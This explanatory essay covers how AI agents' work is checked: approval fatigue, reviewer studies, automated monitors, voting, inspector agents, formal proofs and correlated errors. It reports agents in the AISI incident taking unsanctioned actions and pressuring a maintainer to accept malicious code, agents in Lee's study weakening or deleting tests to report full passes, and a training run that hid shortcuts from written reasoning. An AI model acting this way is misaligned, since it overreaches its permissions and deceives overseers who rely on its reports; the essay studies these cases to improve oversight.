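Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. The figure is weak evidence by itself, because the careful reviewer in the calculation above would approve 98%.

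Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. While the testers did coding work in a test environment, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which another model judges each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused only six commands that the automated check allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

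The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it used the experiment to justify making the automated check the default.

Evidence from real sessions also favors the automated check over manual approval, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen between the two, so they may have used them for different kinds of work.

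Giving people more time to review an agent's work doesn't ensure that they catch its mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used a web agent that showed its plan, actions and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had guessed the price of a child's ticket. Three participants noticed the guess, but none of them got the right answer.

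In the third study, participants spent about four minutes judging each finished answer. Half the answers were wrong. Each participant used the ordinary record of the run for some tasks and a new display for others. The new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary record and 77% with the new display, too small a difference to mean much with 12 people. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new one didn't help them catch more errors. But it raised their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

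Some approval requests give the reviewer too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request for approval was uninformative. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. The reports include only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often approval prevents damage.

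### How supervision changes with experience

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. New users interrupt in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the work done between one user message and the next. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving individual actions to watching and stepping in when needed.

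That reading is plausible, but the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many errors users catch. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Part of the increase may simply result from users no longer approving every action, since a user who does can refuse one without interrupting.

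People can realistically watch most of this work, because half of all turns last about 45 seconds or less. But by January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns ran for over 45 minutes, and few people would watch a turn that long in full. Among other companies' agents that use Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. These figures are estimates by Claude, which tended to overstate human involvement, so the true figures are probably lower.

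The agent can also share the work of supervision by asking for help when it is unsure. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Asking for help doesn't address the many mistakes that agents never notice.

### A reviewer who refused

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had agents attempt a cyber security challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Its investigation has found no real-world harm from these actions.

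In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and pressed a human maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, which is good evidence that a person can stop a harmful action even when an agent is trying to mislead them. The maintainer was well placed to refuse because they could inspect the code and had no stake in the agent finishing its task.

The same incident shows how fragile such protection can be. Nobody at AISI was watching the runs closely enough to intervene. The behaviour began on 25 July, but general security monitoring didn't raise an alert until 28 July. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI writes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance, not on a technical barrier. One refusal is also too little evidence to estimate how many such attempts reviewers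 would catch. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block actions during a run and tightening its controls on internet access.

### What businesses and the law expect

Businesses disagree about whether a person must approve important changes. The technology news site VentureBeat asked companies with autonomous agents whether they let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year. The share in either group fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August, according to Plumb (2026) in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*. In August, 32% already allowed it for some low-risk agents or changes, and 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

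The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at companies with autonomous agents, so the 56% has a margin of error of about nine points from chance alone. The two surveys also reached separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members. More of the August respondents had the final say over buying AI, but the share fell among those with the final say too, from 88% to 61%. The surveys suggest growing caution among these readers, but they don't establish a trend among businesses in general or show its cause.

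In the European Union, the AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the legal text as it stood in July 2026, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
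- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. It doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

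These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to the amending law on EUR-Lex, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then don't have to comply until their design changes significantly. The refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

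The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias looks weak, given the finding that instructions don't prevent it. The duty to design systems for effective oversight is more promising, because it could cover how many decisions a person faces and what evidence they see. Anthropic argues that laws shouldn't require people to approve every action, since this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The company gains from selling agents that need less supervision, but its experiment with the testers supports the argument.

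### Keeping approval for rare actions

The usual response to approval fatigue is to ask people for approval less often. Microsoft, for example, has argued that human reviewers should see only uncertain or higher-impact actions. When Claude classified nearly a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so a person who approved only those would see about eight requests per 1,000 actions.

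In the earlier example of 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, the harness might send 1% to a reviewer. If this 1% includes 80 of the harmful actions, a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly stops 2% of good ones would stop 72 harmful actions and only 18 good ones. The same reviewer would catch 90 harmful actions by reading everything, but only if their attention held up. At the testers' average of 13.6%, reading everything would catch about 14. Selective approval catches more harmful actions whenever reviewers who read everything would catch less than 72% of them.

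Human approval might do better even with a mediocre reviewer. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study caught 13 of 24 wrong answers when they had several minutes for each. At that rate, a reviewer would stop about 43 of the 80 harmful actions they saw.

The weak point is how the harness selects actions for review. If it selects only 10 of the 100 harmful actions, even a perfect reviewer can stop at most 10. It may also be hard to tell in advance whether an action is irreversible, as PocketOS's founder found with his access token. Limits enforced by software are therefore still necessary for actions that the harness doesn't send to a reviewer.

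Employees who receive fewer requests also have time to look at better evidence. If the refund agent asks to refund £40 for "the kettle bought in October", an employee who reads only this description will approve it even if the agent has selected the March order. The harness should instead show the customer's original message next to the date, price and payment details from the shop's own database.

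Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display whose notes were based on the agent's own record. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display marked the requirement as met with a green tick. They suggest that these ticks may have contributed to participants' misplaced confidence.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check by a model that sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. Including the explanations and the results of the agent's tools made the check worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Without them, it still missed 17% of 52 real examples of such actions. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

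People have time to review requests carefully when requests are rare. If eight of every 1,000 actions are irreversible, spending two minutes on each of those eight takes 16 minutes, while glancing at all 1,000 for ten seconds each takes nearly three hours. The shop could also measure how well its employee reviews requests by occasionally adding fake refunds with obvious mistakes, setting the payment system to block them, and counting how many the employee stops.

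## Checking an agent's work step by step

An employee who approves only irreversible actions leaves about 99% of the agent's actions unread. Any of these can introduce a wrong order number, so the shop also needs automatic checks after each step to catch errors before they reach the payment tool.

### What a check can draw on

Checks differ mainly in their evidence. For the refund agent, the options look like this:

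| Evidence | Example | An error that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The same model's second look | The model rereads its choice of order | It misreads the customer's message the same way twice |
| Another model | A second model compares the order with the message | Both models misread the message |
| An executed test | A program confirms that the refund doesn't exceed the price | The March kettle cost the same as the October one |
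| The state of the world | A program finds the payment in the bank's ledger | The right amount went out for the wrong order |
| A formal proof | A proof shows that the payment software can't send more than the price | The customer had no right to a refund |

A model can be used to check almost anything, including whether a photo shows a crack, but the result is the model's opinion. Checks that depend less on a model's judgement answer narrower questions. For example, a ledger can confirm that £40 left the account, but not that it paid for the right kettle.

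### When checking is easier than doing

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. It takes many trial divisions to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633, but a single multiplication confirms that 89 and 97 are correct. Some of the refund agent's work is similar. The agent may have to search a long policy for the clause on breakage, but anyone can read the clause it quotes in a few seconds.

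Checking an agent's work is no easier than doing it when the agent claims that something is absent. If an agent reports that none of 500 complaints mentions an injury, a checker has to read all 500 to confirm it. The same goes for a report that a program has no more defects. Matters of taste are also no easier to check, since someone who can't write a tactful reply to an angry customer may not recognise one.

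The shop can make some steps easier to check by changing what the agent has to submit. If the agent must give an order number, a purchase date and the policy clause it relied on, a simple program can check the number and date against the database and confirm that the clause exists. A person or a model still has to judge whether the clause covers this kettle.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect check

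Let $e$ be the chance that the agent gets a step wrong. The detection rate $d$ is the share of wrong steps that a check rejects, and the false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of right steps that it rejects. The agent redoes each rejected step until the check accepts it. If the attempts are independent, the error rate among accepted steps is

$$e' = \frac{e(1-d)}{e(1-d) + (1-e)(1-f)}$$

The top line is the chance that an attempt is wrong and gets through. The bottom line is the chance that an attempt gets through at all. For an agent that gets 2% of its steps wrong, the results are:

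| Check | Errors among accepted steps | 100-step runs without error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 13% |
| $d$ = 80%, $f$ = 5% | 0.43% | 65% |
| $d$ = 27%, $f$ = 5% | 1.54% | 21% |

The best of the leading models pinpointed the first mistake in 27% of failed software runs, so 27% is a realistic figure for a weak check.

Passing the check multiplies the odds that a step is wrong by $(1-d)/(1-f)$, where $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. With a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the odds fall to about a fifth of their previous value. A check that rejects right and wrong steps equally often doesn't change the odds, however strict it is, so it only wastes time.

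False alarms also increase the number of uncaught errors, because the agent has to redo each correct step that the check rejects and may get it wrong the next time. If the false alarm rate $f$ rises from 5% to 50% while the detection rate $d$ stays at 80%, the share of 100-step runs without an error drops from 65% to 44%, and the agent has to do about twice as much work.

The estimated success rate depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. Suppose half of the agent's errors occur at steps it gets wrong every time. Each wrong attempt at such a step has a 20% chance of passing the check, so with unlimited retries all of these errors eventually pass, and only 30% of runs succeed. If the harness hands a step to a person after three rejections, about half of these errors reach the person. A correct step would be rejected three times in a row only once in 8,000 cases.

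### Whether a model can correct itself

The simplest check is to ask the model to look again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, without any outside feedback. Accuracy fell for every model on school maths problems and on multiple-choice questions that require common sense. Some of the results were:

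| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |

GPT-4 was given 200 questions per test, so its drop in maths is 13 questions. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. An accurate model has few wrong answers to fix, so a review can lower its accuracy by changing even a small share of its right answers. For GPT-4 in maths, a review that corrected half the errors would still lower accuracy if it made more than 2.4% of the right answers wrong.

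Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction, but Huang and colleagues found that some of these studies had used the answer key to stop the model once it was right. With this method, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Random guessing would have produced most of this gain, because each question has only five options. A model that guessed at random among the options it hadn't tried would have reached about 88% after two more attempts.

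Another reported gain, on a writing task, disappeared once the first prompt contained the full instructions. But researchers continued to disagree. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that models did worse after a user challenged their answers, while *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argued that models can correct themselves.

The main change since then is that developers now train reasoning models on problems with known answers or automatic tests and reward them for getting the final result right. This training provides the outside feedback that the 2023 models lacked. Reasoning models often go back over their work before they answer, so self-correction has become part of the first attempt.

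Results from 2025 and 2026 show uneven progress. In Sinha and colleagues' adding task, earlier mistakes didn't make reasoning models more likely to err, but Cheng, Zhu and colleagues found that a model given a flawed draft can still do worse than if it had started from scratch.

Newer models can also judge their own results well. In the robot test from *CodeActionBench*, GPT-6 Astra detected 85% of its 20 failures and wrongly flagged about 2% of its successes. If these rates applied to single steps, the agent that gets 2% of its steps wrong would complete 73% of its 100-step runs without error. Claude Opus 5 recognised only 66% or 73% of its failures, depending on the set-up.

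These agents had also read the results of their actions, which the models in the 2023 experiments could not do, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Twenty failures are too few for a precise rate. But the blanket claim that models can't judge their own work no longer holds. A shop that wants to rely on a self-check can measure $d$ and $f$ on past refunds.

### What written reasoning leaves out

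Reasoning models write out their thoughts, so a supervisor might try to check a step by reading them. This can be misleading, as Google found when it analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run penalised the model for taking shortcuts, which are ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly, but the penalty had accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well.

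According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention them less.

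Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts were disappearing. Even a perfect reader could have detected at most 89% of shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end. The model needn't have intended to hide anything, since training made one kind of text less likely. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite this case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

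This was one small run with an unusual mistake, so the percentages may not carry over to other models. Shortcuts may also be getting rarer. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Written reasoning is still useful for finding errors, since an admitted guess is a good reason to look closer. But the shop still has to check the order even if there is no sign of a problem in the refund agent's reasoning.

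### Voting on every step

The harness can ask a model the same question again from scratch and compare the answers, instead of asking it to review its first answer. Huang and colleagues found that this worked better than a debate among copies of the model. On maths problems, GPT-3.5 was right 76.7% of the time with one answer, 88.2% with a majority vote over nine answers, and 83.0% with a debate that also used nine answers.

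Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting at every step of a very long task. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length. MAKER works as follows:

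1. It splits the task into single moves. Each call to the model contains the rules, a strategy, the last move and the current position, but no longer history that could be full of old mistakes.
2. It discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and asks again.
3. It counts each remaining response as a vote for a move and the resulting position. Once one candidate is $k$ votes ahead of every other, MAKER accepts it and goes on to the next move.

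With $k = 3$, MAKER made every move correctly.

A short argument gives the chance that such a vote picks the right move. Assume that each vote is independent, is right with probability $p$, and otherwise goes to the same wrong move. Take any sequence of votes in which the right move wins. If it contains $w$ wrong votes, it contains $w + k$ right ones, so its probability is $p^{w+k}(1-p)^w$. Now swap every vote. The wrong move wins the new sequence, which has probability $p^w(1-p)^{w+k}$. The first probability is $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$ times the second, whatever $w$ is. Every winning sequence has exactly one such counterpart, so the total chances of a right and a wrong result have the same ratio. Since the two must add up to 1,

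$$P(\text{right move wins}) = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

For a task of $s$ steps, the chance that every vote picks the right move is this number to the power of $s$. With short responses, the model got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong. At that rate, the formula gives these chances of solving the whole puzzle:

| Required lead | Chance of no error in 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | practically zero |
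| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

Each extra vote in an answer's lead multiplies the odds that it is right by about 1,000, so adding one vote per step allows a task to be about 1,000 times longer. The method depends on voting often. If an agent got 1% of its steps wrong and voted only on complete 1,000-step solutions, one solution in 23,000 would be right, and it would take a huge number of solutions before two right ones agreed.

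The formula assumes that the votes on a step are independent, so the main threat to any vote is an error that several attempts share. MAKER's votes were mostly independent. In two separate rounds over 10,000 sampled moves, the model got no move wrong both times. But on the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance, and one move took 18 votes to settle. Discarding suspect responses helped, because about 10% of the responses longer than 700 tokens were wrong.

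Voting also makes results worse when the model is usually wrong. If it picks the right move 40% of the time and the same wrong move the rest of the time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a right result to 23%.

### Voting without a known plan

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well because every move has one right answer, and MAKER's prompt contained a strategy that reduces each move to a simple rule. Meyerson and colleagues point out that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle. They wanted to test whether a model can carry out a plan reliably, and mostly left the question of how to find a plan for later.

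They did try one task for which the system had to find its own steps, multiplying two five-digit or six-digit numbers. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine the results. Others voted on the proposals, and the system then split the simpler problems in the same way. With enough votes, it solved all the five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones. This is encouraging, but many textbooks explain how to split a multiplication, and the answer is a single number.

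A supplier dispute is harder to split into steps. Suppose the agent picks a sound plan 60% of the time and otherwise picks the same bad one. Voting until one plan leads by three votes raises the chance of a sound plan to 77%. Requiring a lead of ten would raise it to 98%, but would take about 48 votes on average. If the agent picks a sound plan only 45% of the time, requiring a lead of three lowers the chance to 35%, so the agent will usually carry out the bad plan, even if it makes no mistakes in the individual steps.

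Plans also differ in wording and detail, so two good plans may not count as the same answer. If ten equally good plans each get 6% of the votes and one bad plan gets 10%, the bad plan tends to win even though 60% of the votes are for good ones. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a model decide which answers are equivalent, which makes the vote depend on that model's judgement.

Wang, Wen and colleagues traced failed runs and found that most went wrong in the plan or the instructions around it. Voting on individual moves would not have fixed most of these faults.

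The refund agent can vote on which order to refund, as long as the harness allows a payment only for the winning choice.

### A second agent as inspector

A separate inspector can look for specific faults instead of comparing answers. Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, tested this on programs that predict how rubber, brain tissue and skin respond when stretched or squeezed. A valid program has to satisfy nine conditions, such as that the simulated material must not create energy when it is stretched and released.

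One agent, the Creator, wrote the program. Another, the Inspector, read the code and judged each condition. If it reported a violation, the Creator revised the program. Both agents used the same underlying model, either Claude Opus 4.7 or Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The researchers then ran numerical tests to find out which of the accepted programs were really valid:

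| Set-up | Valid programs, Claude Opus 4.7 | Valid programs, Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Creator alone | 90% | 47% |
| Inspector reads the code | 95% | 60% |
| Inspector can also run the numerical tests | 93% | 83% |

Without the Inspector, about one in ten programs from Opus and more than half of those from Kimi were physically invalid. Tacke and colleagues conclude that the Inspector makes the process substantially more trustworthy.

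The evidence for this is weaker for Opus than for Kimi. Each figure covers about 120 programs, so the gain from 90% to 95% is six programs and could be due to chance. Of the programs that the Opus Inspector rejected without using the tests, 97% were valid. Since 90% of unchecked programs were valid, rejecting programs at random would have caught at least as many bad ones. A check's rejections improve the accepted work only if it rejects wrong work more often than right work, although Tacke and colleagues see the false alarms as desirable caution. Any real gain for Opus probably came from revisions prompted by the Inspector's comments.

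Kimi's Inspector did little better than chance when it only read the code. Of the programs it rejected, 63% were invalid, compared with 53% of Kimi's unchecked programs. It did much better when it could run the tests.

The Inspector had instructions to run tests only when unsure. Opus mostly followed them, and sometimes missed a violation because it was confident and ran no test. A harness could avoid this by running every test on every program. A failed test proves that a program is invalid, but passing every test doesn't prove that it is valid, because the tests try only a sample of possible deformations.

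### Tests the agent can change

A test result is good evidence only if the agent can't alter the test. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, Lee (2026) studied a prototype in which agents wrote, ran and repaired tests for a large business application. One test required a value to be exactly 5. After repeated failures, an agent rewrote it to accept any value that wasn't zero or empty. In another case, an agent deleted a test it couldn't get to pass, and the final report showed a pass rate of 100%.

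Seven of the ten groups of tests eventually passed, after an average of 4.4 repairs. Because the agents could weaken the tests, the number that passed doesn't show how well the application worked. Lee traces the problem to the agents' feedback, which showed whether a test had passed but didn't describe what the test was supposed to establish. Lee recommends that people approve any change to what a test requires or covers. The study documents individual cases from one prototype and doesn't estimate how often agents weaken tests.

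These agents needed permission to edit tests because their job was to repair them. Most agents don't need that permission. If an agent is fixing the shop's refund software, the harness can keep the tests where the agent can run them but not change them.

Even sound tests may cover only part of a task. The coding agent that passed 225 tests then uploaded its work to the wrong place. Catching this kind of error requires checking the system where the result should appear, in this case by confirming that the user's change request contained the new code.

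For a refund, a program could read the amount, recipient and order number from the ledger and compare them with the shop's records. The program should connect to the ledger directly, because if the agent looks up the payment instead, the shop is again relying on the agent's report.

### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a simple program, called a proof checker, can verify each one. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues that this suits language models well, because a model that invents nonsense does no harm. The checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again. The detection rate in the formula for imperfect checks is then practically 100%, so an agent that is wrong nine times in ten takes longer to finish but doesn't deliver a wrong proof.

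Checking each step makes very long runs possible. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days to produce a computer-checked proof of the theorem, a statement about whole numbers that Andrew Wiles first proved in the 1990s. Claude wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each of these had had a 0.1% chance of containing an unnoticed error, the chance that all were right would have been less than one in a trillion.

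Anthropic and the company Theorem applied the method to software in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source code libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

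The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of the places where these tests enter the code. For every input under 64 MB, they show that the program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Testing alone couldn't rule out a crash, because there are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, too many to try.

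The guarantee covers only code compiled for RISC-V processors, and only the parts of a library that the 239 entry points reach. It relies on a mathematical model of the processor and of the Linux operating system, so it doesn't extend to a chip that behaves differently from the model.

### When the specification is wrong

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, the formal statement of what the program must do. The proof doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out. An image library that turned every photo into a blank square could still be proven never to crash, and a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement that its output be in alphabetical order. To rule out the empty list, the specification also has to require that the output contain every item from the input.

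Specifications can also fail because of simple mistakes. Suppose the shop proves that its software never refunds more than the price of an item, but the database stores prices in pence and the payment tool expects pounds. The price of a £40 kettle is stored as 4,000, so the software may refund £4,000 for it. The proof is still valid, so the proof checker can't detect the mistake.

Having a model write the specification doesn't remove the problem, as Moon and Varshney found with the rule about an empty record. The specification for Fermat's Last Theorem is a single sentence, so a mathematician can compare it with the familiar statement and check the one part that the computer can't. A refund policy, by contrast, has exceptions for damaged goods, late returns and opened boxes, and some of its terms, such as "reasonable use", have no exact definition.

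The shop can test a specification before relying on it by applying it to past refunds, including some known to be wrong. If the specification allows a £4,000 refund for a kettle, someone needs to correct it before Claude or anyone else spends time on a proof.

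## Why a checker's errors must differ from the agent's

A check can't catch a mistake that the checker makes too. Suppose a customer writes that the kettle she bought for her mother arrived cracked, and the refund agent wrongly guesses she means her March order because Mother's Day falls in March. A second model that makes the same guess will approve the refund, but a model that is wrong just as often about other customers would stop it.

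### What independence means

The errors of two systems are statistically independent if knowing that one of them got a case wrong doesn't change the chance that the other got it wrong too. If $A$ is an error by the agent and $B$ is an error by the checker, this means $P(B \mid A) = P(B)$.

Organisational independence means that different people or companies built the two systems without sharing their work. It doesn't guarantee that the systems' errors are statistically independent, because two companies may train their models on the same web pages, and two programmers who have never met may have learned from the same textbook. Statistical independence doesn't always require organisational independence either. All of MAKER's votes on the Towers of Hanoi came from one model, but they were mostly independent because the model's errors were mostly random slips.

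### How often two systems fail together

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the error rates of the two systems, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both systems are wrong on exactly the same cases. The chance that both are wrong is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \quad \text{where } \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) derives this from the definition of correlation. If an error is scored as 1 and a correct answer as 0, the covariance of the two systems' scores is $P(\text{both wrong}) - p_1p_2$, and $\rho$ is that covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, $\sigma_1\sigma_2$.

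Suppose the agent and the checker are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If the correlation between their errors is $\rho = 0.5$, both are wrong in $1\% + 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 5.5\%$ of cases. The share of the agent's errors that the checker catches then falls from 90% to 45%, even though the checker is just as accurate.

Correlation between errors multiplies the rate of joint failure by a larger factor when errors are rare. Two systems that are each wrong once in 1,000 cases are both wrong once in a million if their errors are independent, but about once in 2,000 if their errors have a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$.

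Errors can be correlated because some cases are harder than others. Suppose one case in ten is hard, and the agent and the checker each fail on 55% of the hard cases and 5% of the easy ones. Each is wrong 10% of the time overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, they fail together in 3.25% of cases, which is a correlation of $\rho = 0.25$.

When there are several ways to be wrong, two systems may both fail but give different answers, and comparing the answers then reveals a problem. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the errors that this comparison misses.

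### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voter compares the outputs and selects the majority result. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) notes that Airbus already used two separate programs to control the wing flaps of its A310, and that Swedish railways turned signals red if two programs disagreed. Predictions of very high reliability depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

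To test this, Knight and Leveson had students write 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification, which earlier researchers had already tried out, and were told not to discuss the task with one another. They received 15 worked examples, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that testing wouldn't remove the same common faults from all of them.

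The researchers then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a trusted reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

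Programmers at different universities made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, rather than blaming the specification. The programmers did name similar parts as the most difficult.

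### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and some of his former students objected to these findings. They argued that the programs were small, that the students who wrote them had worked casually and tested too little, and that better-run experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had found few shared errors.

Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after they first presented their results. Their programs had failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in one of the UCLA experiments. The main study the critics relied on had counted identical faults in the code but hadn't tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults are quite different. That study's 64-page specification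 also prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ.

A NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, collected 20 programs from four universities, using a development method close to the critics' own. According to Knight and Leveson, it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. They had the stronger case on this point, since none of their critics had published a test in which independence held. The critics were right that a few hundred lines of student code may not represent industrial software, but Knight and Leveson had already limited their conclusion to the problem they studied.

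They also never claimed that N-version programming was useless, and their figures show that it helped. On average, a single program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, while a majority vote among three programs failed on about 40. But if the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one.

Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption that two programs fail independently at the reliability required when lives depend on them, and that other arguments for it are too weak. US regulators accept about one failure per billion hours in critical aircraft systems, and nobody can test a pair of programs for long enough to observe so low a rate. An engineer can still add a second program for protection, but can't calculate the reliability of the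 pair by multiplying the two failure rates.

### The same task given to coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents instead of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry tests. On a million inputs, 27 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

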